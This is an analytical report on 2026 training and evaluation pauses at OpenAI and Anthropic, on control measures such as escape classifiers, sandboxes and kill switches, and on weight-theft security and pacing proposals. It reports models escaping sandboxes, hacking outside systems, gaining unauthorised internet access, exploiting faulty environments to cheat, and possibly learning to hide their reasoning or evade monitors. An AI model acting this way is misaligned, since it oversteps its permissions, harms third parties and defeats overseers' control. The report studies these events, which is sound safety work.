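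Anthropic then paused three kinds of work on models it had not yet released:

- It stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations.
- It stopped its own cyber evaluations, but only briefly.
- It stopped using higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

Both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pauses. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a new version of Anthropic's monitoring software. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

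#### How the evaluations and training resumed

Anthropic admitted that it had relied mainly on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task, and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes.

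Monitoring during RL is harder because the model is still learning. If the model loses reward whenever the classifier catches it, it may learn to evade detection instead of staying within its limits. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion, though it hasn't explained how.

It also checked records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox tools to reach outside resources. It did find that models had taken advantage of mistakes in the setup, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

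Outside testers had to agree to new practices before they could resume. Cyber tests must have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this each time. Testers should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They must also check that every task is solvable, since a model that can't complete a task honestly is more likely to look for another way.

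In the July incidents, Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Testers should now tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no connection.

#### A pause during a denial

Anthropic did not mention its RL pause when OpenAI announced a pause of its own. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic's 31 August post covers changes made over the previous month, including an RL pause of several weeks. Anthropic therefore had some training on hold when the Axios article came out, unless its pause began right at the end of July and was already over.

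The two statements are consistent if Anthropic meant that it did not need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. An RL run usually draws on many environments, each with its own tasks, tools and way of scoring success. A developer can remove the risky ones and keep training on the rest. OpenAI had stopped RL on whole models, so Anthropic's pause was probably narrower, even if it lasted longer. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its training the affected environments made up.

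Still, the public learned of the pause only after most of the work had resumed. For nearly two weeks, anyone following the news would reasonably have thought that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

No rule required Anthropic to stop, since it had withdrawn its general promise to pause in February.

### The February rollback and the April freeze

In the same post, Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions. Both were about the quality of its training, not an escape or a theft.

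In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to add many disclaimers to its answers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favored them. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before this began, fixed the environments, and resumed training. It did not describe this as a pause.

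In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which might teach them to hide their reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software and had every repaired environment recertified. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and put those environments back only once they were fixed.

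The freeze on changes did not necessarily stop training. Anthropic did not say that its RL runs had stopped for the month, and they could have continued on environments with no known faults.

Anthropic suspects that faulty training helped cause the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations partly based on the incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

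The experiment makes it plausible that the April freeze reduced the number or severity of later escapes. It doesn't show by how much, because Anthropic selected the worst environments, and a normal training run would contain far fewer of them. Anthropic also says human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings, so faulty environments stayed in use after the clean-up.

### What the summer pauses cost

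No outsider has published an estimate of what either company's pauses cost. The closest available figure is for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which experts told Fortune in early August had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. The higher figure is less than a fifth of the cost RAND cited for training GPT-4 years earlier. The estimate doesn't include idle chips, staff time or lost sales.

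OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no sum. Its spokesperson told reporters on 1 September that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because the company then spent more time on safety. "Everything" is an exaggeration, because OpenAI had kept much of its work running. But a delay of some weeks to its most capable model could have lost it customers to a competitor.

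The cost of the RL pauses is harder to judge. OpenAI may have reduced the loss by using the chips for smaller runs or other research. Engineers also had to rebuild the research environments, and some of that work will be useful for every later model. The monitoring cost, by contrast, continues for as long as OpenAI trains and tests models under the new rules.

Outside observers mostly thought the pauses were limited. Axios stressed that neither company was stopping. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) thought the two companies were competing to seem more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, which gave them reasons both to look careful and to keep launching models.

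Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders rather than decided case by case, and he thought serious preventative controls were still missing. OpenAI soon had to deal with another escape.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent practising search tasks in a training run got onto the public internet, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company admits it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not do this.

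OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further. EconoTimes reports that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt began some time after the first run stopped, so it may have been shorter than the full 11 days.

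This pause was shorter than the one in the summer, but apparently broader. In July and August, OpenAI let much of its work continue if it met the new standards. In September, it stopped everything involving tools for its top models, although the escape was far less serious and no one has reported a break-in at another company.

The escape also showed a limit to the summer's improvements. OpenAI had designed its new network barriers so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet, but a month later a model reached it through a single configuration error. OpenAI's monitors detected the escape, and the company stopped the related work in days, rather than the weeks it had taken before. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed.

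By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models also stop. Reaching the internet now triggers an automatic pause, without staff having to decide first. OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to escape.

It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. EconoTimes doesn't say which standards were the problem, so the delay could have been over containment, misuse or something else.

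Anthropic has not announced another training pause since the summer. The halt it announced on 30 November applied to the general release of new advanced models.

### Did any other developer pause?

No training pause by Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer is publicly known. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI.

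Meta had a similar reason to consider a pause. In early August, it disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during a test. An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and given the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The incident was much like those that led Anthropic to pause its outside cyber evaluations. Meta may have done the same without saying so, and the other companies may also have stopped work privately. Anthropic's RL pause is known only because the company chose to disclose it.

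## Why is no training run known to have been stopped over weight theft?

The main reason is probably that such a pause would have had no clear end. Protection against the most capable states could take years to build, and developers write and apply their own rules, so nothing has forced them to wait for it. A theft might also never be discovered, whereas in summer 2026 other organisations noticed what the models had done and told the public. Competition matters too, but it can't be the only reason, because OpenAI paused training twice that year without waiting for its competitors.

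### Does the claim still hold?

As of early December 2026, no developer has said publicly that it stopped a training run mainly because someone might steal the weights. OpenAI came closest in August, when it required better weight protection before some work on Astra could continue, but it hasn't said whether this requirement alone delayed any run.

Anthropic's security effort in April is the next closest case. The company moved researchers off pretraining and RL, partly because Mythos had become worth stealing, but it hasn't said that any run stopped.

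The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the Astra slowdown as possibly the first prompted by cyber concerns, but those concerns were mostly about what Astra could do to other people's computers.

No training run is publicly known to have stopped mainly over weight theft, but OpenAI has made weight protection one of several conditions for continuing.

### Did security keep pace?

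The developers' own explanation is that they had the protection ready when they needed it. Anthropic has the best evidence for this, because it began work on its ASL-3 controls months before launching Claude Opus 4.

That is a fair account of 2025, at least for the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop, but it fits 2026 less well. Anthropic itself said that its exposure was growing faster than its defences in April 2026. After that summer's incidents, it wrote that the urgency of improving its cyber defences was "even higher than we previously believed".

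Anthropic also described two newer risks alongside ordinary weight theft. Its own models might hack their way out of its systems, and attackers might use AI models, Anthropic's or anyone else's, to break in. The second risk makes existing protection less effective, so a developer that kept every control it had in 2025 could still become easier to steal from. RAND defined its security levels in 2024 by an attacker's staff, time and money, and a criminal group with a strong hacking model can presumably do more with the same million dollars.

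Anthropic also hasn't claimed to be secure against states that target it specifically. If those states are the main theft threat to a model like Mythos, security hasn't kept pace, and the lack of a pause needs another explanation.

### Developers judge their own models and security

Before stopping a training run under a safety framework, a developer normally has to decide for itself both that the model is dangerous enough to need more protection and that its own security falls short.

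Developers have been fairly willing to treat a model as potentially dangerous without proof. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. In each case the company also concluded that its security was already good enough, so nothing had to stop. The exception was Astra, and by then OpenAI had just had a very public security failure.

Outsiders might have decided some cases differently. In November, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined how Anthropic had assessed the risk of AI automating its own research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

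This supports the view that self-assessment matters, but self-assessment is only a partial explanation. Even if Anthropic had agreed with METR, its current policy would not have required a pause for weight security. The policy recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but only as advice to the whole industry.

### Rules that changed before they applied

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that might have led to a pause once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. If METR is right that Anthropic's models may have passed a warning point by mid-July, the old rule could have applied within months of its removal. It might also have taken much longer to apply, since the warning point presumably comes some way before the danger itself.

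Anthropic's decision to exclude more insiders from its ASL-3 standard, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, fits the same pattern.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in October between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had withdrawn its commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological safeguards and the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. None of the examples in his summary is a decision to hold back a model because its weights were vulnerable to theft.

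Rule changes can't explain the whole industry's record. Google strengthened some of its recommended security levels in April 2026, and OpenAI kept its instruction to halt development at Critical, yet neither company is known to have stopped a run over weight theft. Google's rule lets it point to equally weak protection elsewhere, and OpenAI's halt depends on how dangerous the model is, so a developer could follow either rule without ever pausing over theft.

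### When would the pause end?

A developer could stop training until no state can steal its weights, but Karnofsky thought reaching that level of security might take years. The SL5 Task Force is aiming to reach it in 2028 or 2029, and the pause would be permanent if the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right.

This is the best explanation for the lack of a long pause. It explains the lack of short pauses much less well, because a developer can improve weight security considerably in weeks or months. Anthropic's April effort included blocking all outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, and OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints during the summer. Either company could have paused its most valuable run until it had finished a list of such measures.

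When OpenAI paused over containment, it chose a set of improvements, made them and resumed. It didn't wait for a sandbox that no model could ever escape, and it doesn't claim to have one now. A month of improvements would also be useful against weight theft, because many thieves are weaker than the best-resourced states. Such improvements can look pointless because the debate about weight theft has usually been about whether a developer can stop a top-priority state operation.

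### What would stopping alone cost?

eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) collects several outside views on rivalry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, thought that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others didn't. OpenAI itself says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

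In the exchange with Calvin, Amodei also said that Anthropic's example puts far more pressure on other companies when Anthropic is at the frontier, which gives him another reason not to fall behind. By that argument, any long pause looks like a loss for safety as well as for sales. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slower pace.

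Still, OpenAI chose to stop for a couple of weeks, and then did it again. Rivalry seems to shorten pauses more than it prevents them.

Rivalry also gives a developer a reason to protect its weights, because a competitor that gets a stolen copy catches up at once. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and could finish a security upgrade by pausing for one month. It would lose one month of its lead by pausing, and all six if its nearest rival stole the weights. On that narrow calculation, the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points (one in six), which few single upgrades are likely to do.

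The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might sensibly decide against a pause that would be good for everyone else. The company weighs its own lead but not the harm that someone might later do to other people with the stolen model, and those people have no say in the decision.

### Who would notice a theft?

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, and the UK AI Security Institute reported what Claude Mythos 5 had done in the institute's tests. The public would therefore have heard something even if the developers had stayed silent.

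The developer may be the only organisation able to notice that its weights have been stolen, and it can decide whether to tell anyone. The press reported the two leaks that RAND counted, in 2023 and 2024, but reporters would have very little to find if a spy agency stole weights and kept its copy private.

A break-in by a model can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. Anthropic discovered it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This larger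 search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A model broke into a real system, and nobody at Anthropic knew for about seven months. The company could still find the incident because it had kept a transcript of what the model did. A human thief leaves no transcript, so security staff have to piece a theft together from records of logins and network traffic, which a skilled intruder will try to avoid or alter. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data help, but a theft that gets past them may leave less clear evidence than the model's break-in did.

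### Could a developer have paused in secret?

It could. The public knows about Anthropic's April security effort and its RL pause only because the company disclosed them on 31 August.

A developer also has a better reason to keep quiet about a security pause than about a containment pause. Announcing that it has stopped training because its weights are badly protected would tell thieves that now is a good time to try stealing them. A sensible developer would fix the weakness first and disclose it later, if at all.

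Even so, a long secret pause is unlikely. Many researchers and engineers would know that a flagship run had stopped for months, and companies have received some credit for pausing. Anthropic's pace of development also reportedly doubled, which fits poorly with a long pause there. A secret pause of a few days or weeks is much more plausible, and nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

### What made the summer pauses possible?

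| | Models breaking out in summer 2026 | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident | Hugging Face announced the attack | The known leaks are old and involved much weaker models |
| Time needed for a fix | Weeks | Weeks or months for single controls; years for the strongest attackers |
| Rivals in the same position | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents | Probably, but developers don't say how exposed they are |
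| Effect of stopping | The model can't act while it isn't running | The saved weights are still there to steal |

The public incident mattered most. OpenAI's first halt came right after the break-in, and a source told Axios that the incident started a broader change in how developers thought about scaling safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and had gone on longer than they first thought. Warnings about weight theft have been public since at least 2023 but have not had this effect.

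Having a quick fix also mattered, because OpenAI could tell staff and investors that training would resume once it had better sandboxes and monitoring. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, told The Verge that the new measures were "probably enough" to stop current agents from causing harm if OpenAI put them in place well. The escape in September suggests that OpenAI hadn't fully done so, but even if this fix needs a second attempt, it is easier to wait for than one that may take until 2029.

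The position of rivals probably mattered less. OpenAI stopped its riskiest work before Anthropic disclosed any incidents of its own, so it can't have been relying on a competitor being in the same position. Anthropic's disclosure may have made it easier for OpenAI to keep its largest run on hold through August, because its closest competitor had similar problems to fix.

The last row of the table may be the least appreciated difference. Pausing RL removed the danger because a model that isn't running can't escape. Pausing training does much less to prevent theft, because a thief can still take the saved copies. A developer that feared a theft this month would gain more by moving the weights to an isolated network or cutting the number of people with access. Those measures slow research without an announced pause, much like Anthropic's effort in April.

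A theft of current weights could lead a developer to stop a training run if the thief published them. The developer couldn't hide the theft, other companies would have to consider whether it could happen to them, and it would be hard to justify training a stronger model on the same systems. Until then, developers are deciding how much to spend on preventing an attack they may never have seen succeed.

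### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can't normally tell whether a developer has stopped a training run or whether its security controls work, though they can read its list of controls, see when its policy changed and notice when it launches a model. Hobbhahn told The Verge that it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about pausing.

METR has examined frontier AI developers more closely than most outside groups have, but its published work has been about dangers other than outsiders stealing model weights. Its pilot study in February and March covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of those agents acting against the companies.

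In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

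They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company's published account of its weight security may likewise make that security look stronger than it is.

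METR's review doesn't establish whether someone could steal the weights. The document it reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and mainly covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In the misalignment section, weight security gets less than a page, in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic lists it there with sandboxing as a measure for blocking harmful actions.

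#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October six METR staff had company computers and desks and could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about how independent such oversight can be.

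Giving an outside assessor extensive access doesn't make the evidence public. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than being able to check the evidence themselves.

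Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR shouldn't be trusted because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the ties and says that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such relationships would normally disqualify an auditor. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, which an evaluator captured by the company would have been unlikely to do.

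The same evaluators might be able to check weight security. When Amodei promised this access in September, he said their job would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which could cover the rules on who may open the weights. But Anthropic's own commitment is only to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so an evaluator could truthfully report that the company had kept its commitment even if a state could still steal the model.

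#### A claim that someone could test

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

Weight security is easier to test. Companies have hired people to break into their own systems for decades, and RAND's security levels describe fairly specific attackers. A developer that says it meets SL3 could give ten experienced professionals several months and $1 million to copy a set of fake weights, then let an independent group report whether they succeeded. It would also have to test its defenses against an insider with real access. A failed attempt wouldn't prove the system safe, but outsiders would learn far more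 from it than from a list of controls.

Testing security this way gets harder at the higher levels. An SL4 test would need about 100 specialists for a year, and no company can hire a team that realistically imitates an SL5 attacker with a billion-dollar budget. At SL5, auditors would have to inspect the design and judge whether it should withstand an attack.

The independent audits that OpenAI promises in its framework would be more useful if the published summaries specified an attacker and whether that attacker could get the weights.

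### Do the pacing proposals cover weight security?

If a developer would lose too much by pausing alone, developers could agree to slow down together. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter urging governments and industry to pace frontier AI development jointly. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for doing so as soon as possible.

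OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity would help determine when a model had reached a limit.

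Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is therefore a plan to negotiate an agreement, and most of the hard decisions have yet to be made.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own figures for pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity, and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he had three objections to relying on it, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, sets out in more detail:

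- **It misses what RL adds.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have hit a limit first, although o3 was the more capable model, with 149 against 137.
- **Developers could cheat cheaply.** They could change their training so that the loss figure looks worse while the model is just as capable.
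- **It would push developers towards more RL.** Kaplan thinks RL carries a greater risk of misalignment, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

None of the published summaries of these proposals lists weight security as a condition. Pachocki's limits would depend on whether developers can understand and monitor their models' behaviour, and Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan's extra measures cover the model and its effect on research. Measuring a model would not show how secure its weights are, because that depends on the developer. Altman and Brockman's requirement for sufficient safeguards is broad enough to include weight security,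 but someone would have to add it explicitly.

There is a strong case for stopping a training run over weight theft. If five developers agree to stop at the same limit for a year, and a state outside the agreement steals one of their models in the second month, it can spend the other ten months training that model further. The five will have given up their lead, and that state may then have the most capable model. The better such an agreement works, the more attractive its members' weights become to everyone outside it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* observes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that falls behind may prefer to steal one.

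Anthropic's current policy already recommends that developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Kaplan's measures could show when that recommendation applies, but the agreement would still need a separate rule on how well each member must protect its weights.

A joint slowdown could also give developers time for security work that they say they can't stop training for on their own. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Verge that "Pacing buys time, not safety". The time would help prevent weight theft only if developers had agreed in advance what security to build, since slower training would not by itself bring them to SL4 or SL5.

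Developers would also have to reveal something about their defences. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepts that publishing loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judges that shared safety measures are worth it. Publishing a poor security rating would be riskier, because it would help attackers choose a target. Developers could instead show the full results to an evaluator and publish only whether they had met the agreed level, but a thief could still learn something from a missed deadline.
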